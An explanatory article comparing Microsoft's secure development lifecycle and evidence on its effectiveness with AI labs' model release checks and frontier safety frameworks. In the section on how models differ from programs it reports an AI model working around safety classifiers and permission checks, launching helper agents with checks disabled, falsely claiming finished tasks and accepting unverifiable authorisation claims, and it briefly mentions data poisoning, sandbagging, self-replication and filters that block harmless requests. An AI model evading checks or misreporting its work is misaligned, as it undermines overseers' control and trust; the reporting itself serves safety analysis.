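# What AI labs can learn from secure software development when building safety checks into model releases

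## What are a secure development lifecycle and a model release pipeline?

A secure development lifecycle, or SDL, is a set of security activities that a company requires at every stage of making software, from design to support after release. Its purpose is to limit vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner did not allow. Microsoft built the best-known SDL between 2002 and 2004, and later schemes, including the US government's, cite it.

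A model release pipeline is the corresponding series of steps by which an AI lab turns data into a model, tests it, adds protections and lets people use it. Labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now run checks during these steps that look much like those in secure software development. They write threat models (structured accounts of what could be harmed, by whom and how, and what will prevent it), ask people to attack the product, and review the results before release. How well these checks suit AI depends on how the two processes work and how a model differs from a program.

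### Why Microsoft stopped work on Windows

In 2001 two worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread through Microsoft's products. The company learned of the first, Code Red, on 13 July. Within two weeks the worm had infected more than 300,000 Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. The second was Nimda. Michael Howard, a security engineer at the company, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the worms led some customers to rethink their use of its web server. Howard belonged to a small group that went from team to team giving advice on secure code, which worked but "simply wasn't scalable". In October 2001 he looked at some bugs in .NET, Microsoft's new programming platform. The bugs were serious enough that the company paused its development, trained everyone working on it and looked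 for more.

That December, Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates. On 15 January 2002, Gates sent all full-time staff a memo, which The Register reprinted in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Gates wrote that when a team had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, "we need to choose security".

The Windows division then did what the .NET team had done, with several times as many people. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, described the exercise to DevX later that year. In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 others. From 1 February everyone stopped other work to build threat models, then review code, attack their own product and look for features they could switch off or run with fewer privileges. They used a database to make sure that an individual developer signed off on every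 file in Windows. Gates had expected this "security push" to take 30 days. It took nearly twice that and cost more than $100 million, as Olavsrud reported in *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (2002). The teams behind Office, SQL Server, Exchange and other products followed, each stopping for one to two months.

A push of this kind squeezes work that should be spread over many months of design and coding into a few weeks. To spread it out, Microsoft's senior management approved a permanent process, whose launch Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* dates to July 2004. In March 2005, Lipner and Howard's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* still described the SDL as "becoming mandatory". It covered any software that would handle personal or sensitive information, run inside an organisation or connect to a network. Few products were exempt. The paper's example is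 a series of games for very young children, and even those could not interfere with the security of the operating system underneath.

### The phases and what each produces

Lipner and Howard added their security work to Microsoft's existing development process. Although that process is described as a straight line through its milestones, teams returned to requirements and design while they were coding, and kept a working version of the product at almost every point.

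In the requirements phase, the product team asks a central security team for an advisor, known inside Microsoft as the "security buddy". The advisor reviews the plans, tells the product team which milestones and exit criteria it must meet based on the project's size and risk, and stays with the team until release. The phase produces planning documents that set out the security goals and the security features that customers or certification schemes require.

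In the design phase, the team also writes a security architecture, which identifies the components that must work correctly for the whole to be secure. It documents the attack surface, roughly the parts of the software that an attacker can reach, and has to question every addition to it. Then it writes a threat model for each component in fixed steps: listing the assets the component handles, listing the interfaces through which someone could get at them, identifying the harm that could follow and how likely it is, and choosing a countermeasure. A team may also set extra conditions for shipping. For example, a team updating a heavily attacked product might require that no outsider report a vulnerability in the new version for some period, as a sign that its own process is finding the flaws first.

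During implementation, developers follow coding standards that discourage error-prone constructions. They run static analysis tools, which scan source code for known types of mistakes, and fuzzing tools, which feed a program malformed input to see what breaks. Because these tools miss some problems, trained developers also read the code. The threat models help everyone decide which code to examine most closely.

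The security push now takes place in the verification phase, when the software has all its functions and outside users are trying it. Lipner and Howard call this timing a "historical accident" because the products in question happened to have reached that phase in early 2002. They decided to leave it there because a late push covers the finished version and lets the team review old code carried over unchanged from earlier releases.

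The release phase consists of the Final Security Review, described below. In the support phase that follows, the product team needs people ready to evaluate vulnerability reports and publish advisories and fixes. The team also holds a post-mortem on reported vulnerabilities, which may lead to a new check in the scanning tools or a review of a whole subsystem. Lipner and Howard expected this work to continue indefinitely, because even if a team shipped software with no flaws recognisable at the time, someone would invent a new attack.

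### The Final Security Review

The Final Security Review is a release gate, which means a product cannot go forward until it meets stated conditions and someone with authority approves. Microsoft introduced the review in late 2002 and early 2003, before releasing Windows Server 2003, and it significantly affected that product's default settings.

The central security team does the review so that someone outside the product team judges the work. It takes place two to six months before the software is complete, depending on the software's scope. The code must be stable by then, with few non-security changes still to come. The reviewers answer one question: "From a security viewpoint, is this software ready to deliver to ..."

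The advisor first tells the product team how broad the review will be and what resources the team must supply. The team fills in a questionnaire and sits for an interview. The reviewers then re-examine bugs that were first recorded as security problems but later judged to have no effect on security. Lipner and Howard say this is to make sure that the analysis was correct. An outside check is useful here because a bug that loses its security label no longer blocks the release, and the people who removed the label may well have had a deadline to meet. The reviewers also check whether the software would withstand vulnerabilities recently reported in similar products. For a major version, they add penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, and they may bring in outside contractors.

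Lipner and Howard write that the review is "not simply a pass/fail exercise". Nobody could find every remaining vulnerability in software the size of Windows, so a pass could never mean that none were left. The review gives the product team and top management a picture of how well the software is likely to withstand attack. If the penetration testers find many bugs, the earlier phases were inadequate and the testers have probably missed other bugs. The correct response is to return to those phases and fix the cause, for example through better training or tools, because fixing only the bugs found before shipping would leave the others in place.

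### How the idea spread and loosened

Microsoft released the SDL to the public in 2007, as early counts of security bulletins were improving. Jacob West, who helped write several editions of the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), recalls that guidance like Microsoft's was too closely tied to one company's way of working to be a useful yardstick for others. The BSIMM, which began in 2008 with interviews at nine firms, describes what companies actually do and prescribes nothing. The ninth edition, *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9* by McGraw, Migues and West, tracked 116 activities at 120 firms. The sixteenth, from the security company Black Duck (2026), covers 111 organisations. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft revision from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts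 practices into four groups: prepare the organisation, protect the software, produce well-secured software, and respond to vulnerabilities. Unlike the BSIMM, it specifies outcomes, but it leaves the choice of tools open. It also states that it is not intended as a checklist, although federal agencies had already made an earlier version the basis for attestation, a supplier's signed statement that it follows required practices.

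Faster shipping changed Microsoft's own process too. A review that starts two to six months before completion requires a completion date. By March 2024 Microsoft was shipping cloud services daily, sometimes several times a day, and it described a "continuous SDL" in which automated tools measure security throughout development and store the evidence for each requirement. In 2023 it added six requirements, retired six and made major changes to 19. Sammy Migues, another BSIMM author, was more critical of the general trend, saying he saw companies stretching older processes "vanishingly thin" to fit into automated build pipelines.

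### The life of a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides AI development into six stages that often overlap. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In the second stage, pretraining, they run the data through a network whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next attempt. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

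The third stage, post-training, shapes that base model for use. Developers train it further on selected examples, and they reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. Along the way the lab saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints or snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also mentions a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which is useful for finding out what a model can do when nothing restrains it. (A system card is the report that a lab publishes with a model, describing its tests, results and safeguards.)

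Evaluations, which are repeatable tests of what a model can do or tends to do, therefore begin while the model is still changing. Microsoft's reviewers in 2003 could insist that the software stop changing before they began. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, Anthropic ran automated tests of chemical and biological weapons capability on several snapshots of the model and reported the highest score on each test. Red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail or do harm, and trials with human participants took longer. Anthropic ran both on an earlier snapshot and relied on the automated scores to show that the released model had comparable abilities.

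The fourth stage joins the model to other components, and many of the safeguards are added here. A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a model. Some safeguards change the model itself, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others are placed around it, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Developers layer them so that the failure of one does less damage, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Lipner used the same phrase in 2002 for his aim that an attack on Windows should need two failures to succeed. Because many safeguards are outside the weights, developers can release the same model in more than one form. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights. The public gets Fable, with extra blocks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users can get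 Mythos, with some of those blocks relaxed.

Deployment often starts inside the lab. This internal deployment, which can happen before or without public release, carries its own risks because the model may be working on the company's systems. Before opening an early version of Mythos Preview to widespread internal use on 24 February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage its infrastructure, the first time it had arranged such a check. A lab then releases the model publicly if it decides, under its own published rules, that the risks are acceptable. Most leading labs host the model and let customers use it over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". In the last stage, developers monitor how people use the system and update it, often by further fine-tuning or by changing the components around the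 model, without repeating the pretraining.

### Where a model differs from a program

NIST and Microsoft have both expanded their older frameworks to meet the additional needs of AI models. In July 2024, NIST published a supplement to its *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF) on AI model development. Microsoft (2026) has extended its SDL to AI, including processes for releasing models and mechanisms for shutting systems down, and acknowledges that traditional threat models do not account for attacks specific to AI.

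One difference is that a model acquires its behaviour from data rather than having it written by programmers, and the same request can produce different outputs. Software testing has some randomness too, since a fuzzer runs for a limited time and may miss a bug, but a bug it finds can usually be reproduced. A model may show a bad behaviour only some of the time. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and in very rare cases launching helper agents with the checks disabled. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 independent runs would miss the behaviour about nine times out of ten, and a million completions in ordinary use would contain about a hundred cases.

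A flaw in a model therefore has no line of code to correct. An engineer who finds a buffer overrun, a common error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, can change the faulty lines, rerun the tests and send out a patch. A lab that finds its model too easily persuaded to do things it shouldn't can train it further, put a filter in front of it or restrict who uses it. Each of these fixes may have side effects. The filters on Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests, which Anthropic accepts in exchange for a wider safety margin. Behaviour also tends to change in several ways at once from one model to the next. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Sometimes the cause of a flaw lies in the training data, so reading the code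 would not reveal it. Microsoft gives the invented example of a login system that accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle as proof of identity because an attacker has poisoned its training data.

The definition of a vulnerability also fits models badly, because some of the danger comes from a model doing what its makers built it to do. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, an ability as useful to attackers as to companies defending their software. Anthropic had no flaw to patch, so it gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive work instead of releasing it generally. The closest rule in Microsoft's SDL is probably that features few people need should be off by default. That rule protects the computer's owner, whereas limits on a capable model mostly protect third parties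 from the person using it.

A lab that hosts its model can withdraw it after release. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. Nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Boxed software had a milder version of this problem, since copies of Windows stayed on customers' machines and Microsoft could only offer updates. In 2002 Gates complained that a new e-mail virus spread only to systems whose owners had not installed the available updates. Most of those owners stood to gain from the patch, but someone who has downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to install a safer version. For open-weight models, much of what the SDL leaves to the support phase therefore has to happen before release.

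## Did secure development lifecycles make software safer?

An SDL should leave fewer vulnerabilities for outsiders to find after release, so the natural test is to count what they find. Microsoft did this early, and its counts fell sharply. But the number of reported flaws depends on both how many flaws the software contains and how hard people look for them, and almost nobody has recorded how hard people looked. None of the main studies randomly assigned teams to work with or without an SDL. They are after-the-fact comparisons, some much better than others. They make it likely that SDLs helped, but give little idea of how much or which parts of the process made the difference.

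### Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003

Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system built with most of the activities that became the SDL. Windows 2000, the server system before it, was built with none of them. Lipner and Howard compared the two by counting security bulletins, the notices Microsoft publishes when it fixes vulnerabilities, that were rated critical or important in the first year after each release. They counted 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61% (Naraine, 2005, *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*).

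Counting bulletins over equal periods makes sense, because an older product has had longer to collect them. But several other things changed between the two releases, and each could have affected the count.

Windows Server 2003 had more cautious default settings. These were a deliberate part of the SDL, so they don't count against it as a whole, but they affect how to interpret the fall in bulletins. Switching off a flawed component protects most customers but doesn't fix the flaw. If Microsoft then rated the flaw as less severe because few customers were exposed, its bulletin could drop out of a count limited to the top two severity ratings.

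Windows 2000 had been on sale for about three years when Windows Server 2003 replaced it, and outsiders had been finding security holes in it throughout. Microsoft could fix those holes in any code the two systems shared before the newer one shipped, so the count would probably have fallen somewhat even if the developers had not changed how they worked.

Attackers' attention changed too, though it is hard to say whether it rose or fell. The worms of 2001 had made Microsoft's server software a famous target, which should have raised the later count. But a new server system has few installations in its first year. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked at four older operating systems and saw hints that discoveries increase for a while after release, perhaps because more people are using the product. A one-year count may therefore end before most of the searching has begun.

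Bulletin counts are also an imperfect measure. One bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities, so a company that bundles more fixes together publishes fewer bulletins. Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so it rated the old bulletins retroactively under its later system. Nothing suggests that it skewed the ratings, but it had an interest in seeing a fall.

Finally, Naraine reports that Microsoft's total number of bulletins across all products fell from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004. Subtracting this decline from the Windows result as a background trend would be wrong, because the security pushes of 2002 may have caused part of it.

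Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to make conclusive claims and noted that the samples were small and the periods short. Their conclusion is bolder, stating that Microsoft's experience "indicates that the SDL is effective", but their earlier caution fits the data better.

Lipner and Howard also compared bulletin counts for two products before and after a security push. The SQL Server and Exchange teams each put the results of their push into a service pack, a release that collects fixes for an existing product. Lipner and Howard counted bulletins for 24 months before and after the SQL Server pack, and for 18 months before and after the Exchange one, and report improvements in both. Unlike the Windows comparison, this design keeps the product and most of its customers the same. But the product is older in the second period, so counts could fall because people have already found many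 of the easier flaws. And if a team holds its push after an unusually bad period, the next one will probably look better even if the push had no effect.

Microsoft's most striking early figure is for the web server built into Windows Server 2003, for which it issued only one bulletin in the two years after release, about a component that was off by default. In May 2003, Rescorla found 100 vulnerabilities listed in a public database for all versions of Microsoft's web server combined. The two figures measure different things over different periods, and Rescorla's was a rough tally from before he cleaned the data. Still, the gap is wide enough that differences in counting alone seem unlikely to explain it. The figures don't show whether the improvement came from better code or from having less of it switched on.

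### The later trend

Microsoft (2011) followed up with a progress report on the years 2004 to 2010. It covers both the reduction of vulnerabilities and the development of mitigations, which make the remaining vulnerabilities harder to exploit. A major section deals with these mitigations, according to Threatpost's *Microsoft Cites Progress in SDL Report, Advocates More Adoption of ASLR, DEP*. Data execution prevention (DEP) stops the processor from running data as code. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker cannot easily find them. Counting bulletins misses the benefit of both, because a flaw still gets a bulletin even if hardly anyone can now exploit it.

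A longer series is also harder to interpret than the first comparison because the whole industry was changing. Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Targets Botnets in Software Security Report* (2010) cites Microsoft's regular threat survey, which found that software vulnerabilities had been declining since the second half of 2006. ESJ's *Security Vulnerabilities Down but Still Strong* (2011), covering the next edition, describes disclosures as down "across the board". A fall at Microsoft in those years could therefore partly reflect the industry-wide decline, and totals alone cannot show how much the SDL contributed. In the survey, Microsoft credited "better development practices and quality control" for the general decline. If that is right, other companies' versions of the SDL may have helped to cause the decline, and comparing Microsoft with the industry would make the SDL look less useful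 than it was.

### Trying the same attacks on two versions

A better approach is to check the old and new versions for the same vulnerabilities. Microsoft's engineers did this while developing Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, taking vulnerabilities that outsiders had reported in earlier versions and checking whether they would affect the new one. Lipner and Howard write that changes already planned, but not yet public, eliminated a significant number of them, though they give no figure. The outsiders did not know about those changes, so differences in attackers' attention cannot explain the result. But the outsiders were searching earlier versions, so the exercise could not reveal any flaws that the new one had introduced.

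Microsoft later cited tests by Dan Kaminsky, an outside security researcher, who ran fuzzing tools against several generations of Office. By Lipner's account, Office 2003 produced 126 exploitable vulnerabilities and Office 2010 produced seven potential ones, a fall of 94%. This is probably the best evidence Microsoft has offered about the software itself, because one person tested both versions and the counts didn't depend on waiting for people to report vulnerabilities.

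The test has limits. Fuzzing was already part of the SDL by 2005, and a team that fuzzes its own product will remove the flaws that fuzzing finds. A tester who then uses the same method will see more improvement than an attacker who reads the code or looks for a weakness in the design. Other changes made in the seven years between the two versions may also explain some of the improvement. The test shows that Office became much more resistant to one common kind of attack. That is much firmer evidence than the bulletin counts provide, but it doesn't show that the SDL made Office safer overall.

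### Old code and new code

Independent researchers have mostly studied open-source software, because anyone can read its code and its history. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter examined OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. OpenBSD did not use Microsoft's SDL, so the study is about sustained attention to security in general. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and fifteen versions, beginning with version 2.3 in May 1998. For each one, they read back through earlier versions of the source code to find when it first appeared.

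Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already there when the study began. Old code had only about its share of the flaws, since at least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first. A company that introduces an SDL for new work should therefore expect most of its vulnerabilities to keep coming from code that never went through the SDL. This supports Microsoft's choice to keep a late security push that covers old code as well as new.

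Ozment and Schechter also found that reports of the old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to put down to chance. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found about two thirds of the original flaws by the end. But progress was slow. Half of the flaws that people did find took more than two and a half years to surface, which is another reason to distrust a count that stops after one year. The researchers could not measure how much effort people had put into searching, so some of the decline may only mean that people had turned their attention elsewhere.

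In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 vulnerabilities from nine years of Firefox. For each release, they calculated the number of vulnerabilities per million lines in the whole release, in its inherited code and in its new code. OpenBSD's overall density fell with almost every release, but the density in new code fluctuated without settling at a lower level. Firefox showed much the same pattern. Shi and colleagues conclude that both products became more secure while "today's developers do not necessarily produce more secure code".

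If so, the gains came more from finding and fixing flaws in code that remained in use than from programmers learning to avoid them. That would weaken the case for the training and coding standards in an SDL, although neither project tested Microsoft's version.

The decline for whole releases may also be smaller than it looks, because recent releases contain flaws that nobody has found yet. Shi and colleagues warn that the last few releases may be worse than their figures show. They estimate that one in ten OpenBSD vulnerabilities lasted more than seven years before a fix, so the undercount could reach back well beyond those releases. It is also uncertain when each vulnerability was introduced. Shi and colleagues traced the lines changed by each fix back to the release that introduced them, using both the earliest and the latest plausible release. For OpenBSD, the two estimates agreed in only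 38% of cases.

### Whether finding holes helps at all

Rescorla, writing before either of these studies, doubted that finding vulnerabilities improved software much. In his simple model, discoveries should become rarer as people remove vulnerabilities from a program's limited stock. If discoveries continue at a steady rate, the stock must be so large that removing a few makes little difference.

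He tested this on Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no clear downward trend in any of them. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a convincing decline. Even with assumptions that favoured finding holes, he estimated that removing half the vulnerabilities would take about two and a half years.

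Publishing a hole also has a cost, because attackers learn about it and many users are slow to install the fix. Rescorla argued that disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

p × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

where p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the same hole, the private cost is the damage done while only attackers know of it, and the public cost is the damage done after everyone does. Suppose the private cost is half the public cost. Disclosure then pays only if p is above two thirds. If the stock of holes is huge, the chance that an attacker will hit on the same one is tiny, and it would be better to leave it alone.

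Ozment and Schechter's result is the main reply to Rescorla's. They dated each flaw from the source code, whereas Rescorla relied on a database that often omitted older affected versions, which makes flaws look newer than they are. They also deliberately chose a project whose developers worked hard to remove flaws. Both results can be right if the number of remaining flaws falls where developers search for them systematically and barely changes elsewhere.

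Rescorla's argument about the downsides of finding vulnerabilities also has less force against an SDL, because it concerns holes that become public after release. When a developer removes a vulnerability before shipping, attackers learn nothing and customers have nothing to install, so the fix places almost no burden on the public. Rescorla notes that the calculation changes if a company can fix a hole without revealing it. But his doubt that testing does much to shrink the stock of vulnerabilities still applies. If testing after release barely reduces that stock, there is no obvious reason why a few more weeks of testing before release would do much better.

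### When better practice goes with more reported flaws

Another approach is to compare many projects and check whether the more careful ones have fewer vulnerabilities. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, did this for packages, which are reusable code that programmers download and build into their own software. They used the OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool that inspects a project's public files and scores it out of ten on each of a list of practices, such as having a second person review code. They expected packages with higher scores to have fewer reported vulnerabilities, but those packages tended to have more, by about half a vulnerability for each extra point on the overall score.

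The most likely explanation is popularity, which Zahan and colleagues did not control for. The packages in the sample averaged 72 million downloads. A package with many users tends to have more contributors and better habits, but also more people testing and attacking it. Some practices may also produce reports directly, such as publishing a security policy, which is one of the items on the Scorecard and normally tells outsiders how to report a flaw.

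The sample made the problem worse because the researchers built it from databases of reported vulnerabilities, so all 2,422 packages had at least one. If good practice had kept some packages free of reports altogether, they could not have been in the sample.

The researchers also tried to predict the number of vulnerabilities in a package from its scores on the individual practices. Three of their four models explained between 9% and 12% of the variation between packages, and the fourth did slightly worse than guessing the average every time. The scores therefore predicted a package's vulnerabilities poorly. This leaves open whether the practices work, because a practice can matter a good deal and still explain little of the variation if popularity, size and luck matter more, or if the tool measures the practice badly.

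Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, studied the question again using about 146,000 packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. They allowed for each project's age, size, downloads, contributors and dependencies (the other packages it relies on), and also matched projects that were alike in these respects but differed in their practices. This time, projects with higher scores tended to have fewer vulnerabilities and to update outdated dependencies faster. The result was less clear for the time taken to replace dependencies that had known flaws, where the matching suggested that the type of project mattered more than its practices.

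Zahan and Williams attribute the earlier result to a small sample and incomplete data, but their change in what they counted may matter as much. The 2022 study counted every reported vulnerability, and none of its packages had one still unfixed. The 2025 study counted only unfixed vulnerabilities, including those in a project's dependencies. A project that found and fixed twenty flaws would score badly on the first measure and perfectly on the second. The newer study is stronger, but it is mainly evidence that careful projects keep their software up to date. It remains unclear whether they write fewer flaws in the first place.

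The history of OpenSSL shows the same problem inside a single project. OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and private keys from servers that used the library. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, reports that the project at the time had no full-time developers, no policy for handling vulnerabilities and about $2,000 a year in donations. After Heartbleed, it got more money and people. The developers began to require reviews of all new code, cleaned up the existing code and tested it with fuzzers. They also more than tripled the number of unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately.

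| Period | Vulnerabilities reported | Per year | Average severity (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | 64 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 2014–2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| 2017–2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

Yearly vulnerability counts are a poor measure of how secure OpenSSL was. The count rose more than sevenfold just as its developers started to take security seriously, but only five of the 91 vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. The rest were older, and earlier counts were low because few people had looked. The counts also barely reflect the later improvement. People reported seven vulnerabilities a year in the four years before Heartbleed and about as many in 2017 to 2019, although the later ones were less severe.

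Walden suggests judging a project by its activity and practices rather than by raw counts, for example by whether it meets the criteria for a best-practice badge that the Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative set up after Heartbleed. This proposal is less convincing than his case against raw counts. The criteria would have given a warning about OpenSSL, though perhaps a weak one, since the project already met 62% of them before it was reformed. Replacing a poor measure of results with a measure of effort is also risky, because a team can meet the criteria without making its software any safer.

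### Removing a whole class of error

Most of an SDL depends on people noticing mistakes. Another option is to make a certain kind of mistake impossible or nearly impossible. Google has been doing this in Android by writing new code in the programming language Rust.

The older languages C and C++ leave the programmer to manage memory. Mistakes can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, which attackers can often exploit. Training and review have not eliminated these errors. Shi and colleagues found them among the most common vulnerabilities in both OpenBSD and Firefox, and the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* attributes over 60% of Android's high-severity vulnerabilities to memory errors. Rust's compiler rejects programs that break its rules for using memory, except in sections the programmer has marked "unsafe".

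Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 memory-safety vulnerabilities made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

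That ratio may overstate Rust's advantage. Google's figure for C and C++ is historical, and people have had much longer to search that code for vulnerabilities. The ratio also depends on how vulnerabilities are counted. Ozment and Schechter's figures for OpenBSD, which is also written in C, work out at about seven reported vulnerabilities of all kinds per million lines. Compared with that rate, Rust would be about 30 times better instead of several thousand times. Google's programmers may also have chosen Rust for parts of the system that were easier to get right.

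Even so, this is stronger evidence than anything available for a whole SDL. The mechanism is clear, and it predicts that one class of flaw should shrink as the share of new code in unsafe languages falls, which is what happened. Attackers are unlikely to have lost interest in memory errors alone. Vander Stoep also compares Rust and C++ changes of similar size, written largely by the same pool of engineers. Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Teams are less likely to skip a safety measure near a deadline if it also saves them time.

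Rust does not fix a badly designed login page, and it did not make other defences unnecessary. The one flaw that Google found was a buffer overrun in unsafe code, and a separate protection in Android's memory system would have stopped attackers from exploiting it. Using Rust is also consistent with the SDL, because Lipner and Howard had already listed strongly typed languages, which enforce rules about how a program may use its data, among the techniques to consider at the design stage. The Android figures suggest that design choices like this one deserved more of the effort than they usually got.

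AI labs have no equivalent of Rust for a model's behaviour, because nobody can guarantee that training will make a model follow a given rule. But they can design the software around the model to make some failures impossible, however the model behaves. For example, a model with no means of sending e-mail cannot leak data by e-mail.

### What a lab should record

Rescorla ended his paper by asking for better records, which he thought would make questions like his much easier to answer "in five years or so." Eighteen years later, Zahan and colleagues still complained that vulnerability data was scarce. AI labs are at an earlier stage and could avoid the same gap, mostly by recording things they know at the time and will not be able to reconstruct later.

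The most important thing to record is how hard people searched for flaws. For every round of red teaming or automated testing, including rounds that find nothing, a lab should note the hours, the number of attempts, the tools and the testers' experience. Suppose testers find 40 ways around one model's safeguards in 10,000 hours and 20 ways around its successor's in 2,000 hours. The count has halved even though the rate has risen from four to ten per thousand hours. For flaws found after release, the lab also needs to record how much the model was used and which safeguards were active.

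Labs have one advantage over Ozment and Schechter, who had to read old source code to learn when a flaw first appeared. A lab that has kept its earlier model snapshots can run a newly discovered attack on each one to find the first version where it works. The lab must also keep the filters and instructions used with each version, because the flaw may come from those. Because a model's responses vary, the lab should repeat every attack many times and record how often the attack succeeds.

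Kaminsky's test of Office is worth copying too. A lab could run a fixed set of attacks against every new model and hide part of the set from the people who train the model. Otherwise the test will measure how well they have prepared for it. Old attacks become less informative, so the lab should add new ones and run them on older models as well.

A lab should write its rules for rating the severity of flaws before the results arrive and, where possible, have someone apply them without knowing which model a flaw came from. If it merges similar reports, it should keep the originals so that others can count them differently. The same record should include flaws that staff catch before release and the check that caught each one. Otherwise, if the lab gets better at catching problems early, the only evidence will be a drop in outside reports, which could equally mean that fewer outsiders were looking.

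Labs cannot isolate the effect of a new check from records alone, because much else changes between one model and the next. Microsoft introduced training, threat models, code review and new default settings at nearly the same time, so nobody can say what each contributed. A lab could introduce a new check to its product teams in random order and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. Labs release too few major models to compare whole models this way, but they could try it on their many smaller products, tools and safeguards.

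## How do AI labs decide whether a model may be released?

Most large AI labs decide by following a frontier safety framework, a lab's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. These rules usually include capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the lab must strengthen its protections. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework and nine of them had set thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

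Labs revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the fifth version since February. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was at version 2 in December 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was at version 3.0. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to show how its practices meet Californian and European law, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as its foundation. The two OpenAI documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and the newer one also depends on legal thresholds for computing power.

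### Which abilities count as dangerous

All the large labs watch for models that could help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI also tracks cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, in which models speed up the development of better models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it keeps a separate list of dangers that it cannot yet understand or measure well enough. These include autonomous replication, where a model copies itself and keeps itself running, and sandbagging, where it deliberately does badly on a test. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Meta's framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

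Anthropic has four thresholds. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use existing chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the novel-weapons threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. The misalignment threshold applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth threshold covers automated research and development, though Anthropic currently assesses it only for research on AI. None of the four covers cyberattacks by users, although METR lists cyber operations among the threats in version 2.2.

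Thresholds that sound alike can differ a lot because labs compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI's "High" level for biology requires a model to give novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If anyone could already download a rival's model that helps novices with a known pathogen, a new model of equal ability would cross OpenAI's threshold but perhaps not Meta's, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

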